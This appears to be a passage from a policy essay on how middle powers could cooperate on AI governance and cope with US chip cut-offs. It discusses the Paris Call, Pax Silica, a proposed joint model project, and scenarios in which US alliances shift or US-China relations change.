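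That conclusion is too broad, because the United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20 and helped write many of those documents. Official statements are also weak evidence of what a government would do under pressure. The evidence for individual countries is better. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, and RUSI reports that its national AI programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese open model. Having both suppliers gives Singapore a fallback if one cuts it off, but Washington could make chip licences conditional on Singapore dropping Chinese technology.

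The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security tries to bring in American companies without their government. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The promises would be weakest in a dispute with Washington, because an American company has to obey a US order even if it conflicts with the Paris Call.

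### How far could they get without American technology?

| Task | Could middle powers do it without American chips and models? |
|---|---|
| Write rules and share incident reports | Yes, though American companies could withhold information |
| Test open models | Yes, with chips they already own |
| Run AI for hospitals and ministries | Mostly, with European or Chinese open models that are some months behind |
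| Train one of the world's best models | Not for years, because they have no comparable supply of chips |

Chips already in Europe would keep working after a cut-off, but their value would fall quickly. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year and Europe could buy none, its share of that stock would fall by three-quarters in two years. Chinese chips could replace some of the lost supply, but Europe would then depend on China for them.

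Middle powers would therefore do better to prepare for an interruption than to seek complete independence. A hospital, for example, could keep an open model ready on its own computers and practise switching to it, so that an interruption would lower the quality of the service rather than end it overnight.

### If the alliance shifts

Amodei's coalition would still have a purpose if the United States turned away from its allies, because those allies would want protection from AI-powered attacks and repression. But he does not explain who would decide that the United States no longer met the coalition's standards, or what the other members could do about it.

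Whether a country kept participating would depend on what it had already paid. A Pax Silica member could stop attending meetings and lose little, but a member of Belfield's project would find it much harder to leave because its money would have gone into data centres in the United States. An ally that had paid $30 billion towards a $300 billion project could lose its access within hours.

Belfield offers two ways to give members access to the model. The project could run it centrally and let members use it over the internet, which protects it better from theft, or send the model's weights to licensed organisations in each country. After a break with its allies, Washington could switch off the central service, but it could not easily disable a copy in Paris or Tokyo. Allies should insist on such copies before they pay into the project, even if securing them is expensive.

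Neither side could enforce the original bargain without hurting itself. Washington could withhold chips, and the allies could withhold the machines and memory needed to make them. A treaty that required several months' notice before any cut-off would at least give hospitals and banks time to switch. It would also be easier to revive than a private promise between two leaders.

Recovery could take days, as in June 2026, or more than a decade, as after 1946. Cooperation on intelligence and defence helped Britain and the United States rebuild their nuclear partnership, so allies should keep AI disputes from spreading to those areas. They should also keep their own researchers working on open models, because a country with nothing to offer would have a weak case for readmission.

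### If the United States and China reconcile

If relations with China improved, there would be much less reason to deny it chips, but the reasons for testing models and finding more than one supplier of minerals would remain. Belfield's fifth phase would become easier, since the joint project could admit Chinese inspectors while keeping its models secret.

Partners would probably start competing for Chinese customers, as CoCom's members did in the 1970s. New mines would also struggle to compete with cheap Chinese minerals unless governments guaranteed a minimum price. No member could stop an American president from allowing chip sales to China, as Trump did with the H200 even during the rivalry. Allies that had given up Chinese sales at Washington's request would then have lost revenue for a policy that Washington had abandoned.

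If relations worsened again, the coalition could quickly restore its export controls but could not take back the chips or knowledge it had shared. It would recover best if its members had kept their testing teams and a list of alternative suppliers while relations were better.

Middle powers would face less pressure to choose a side, but Washington and Beijing might settle the rules without them. The two governments' incident channel, for example, does not include third countries, even when an American or Chinese model breaks into one's power grid by mistake. The countries that signed the Paris Call could ask for copies of any alert about their own networks.
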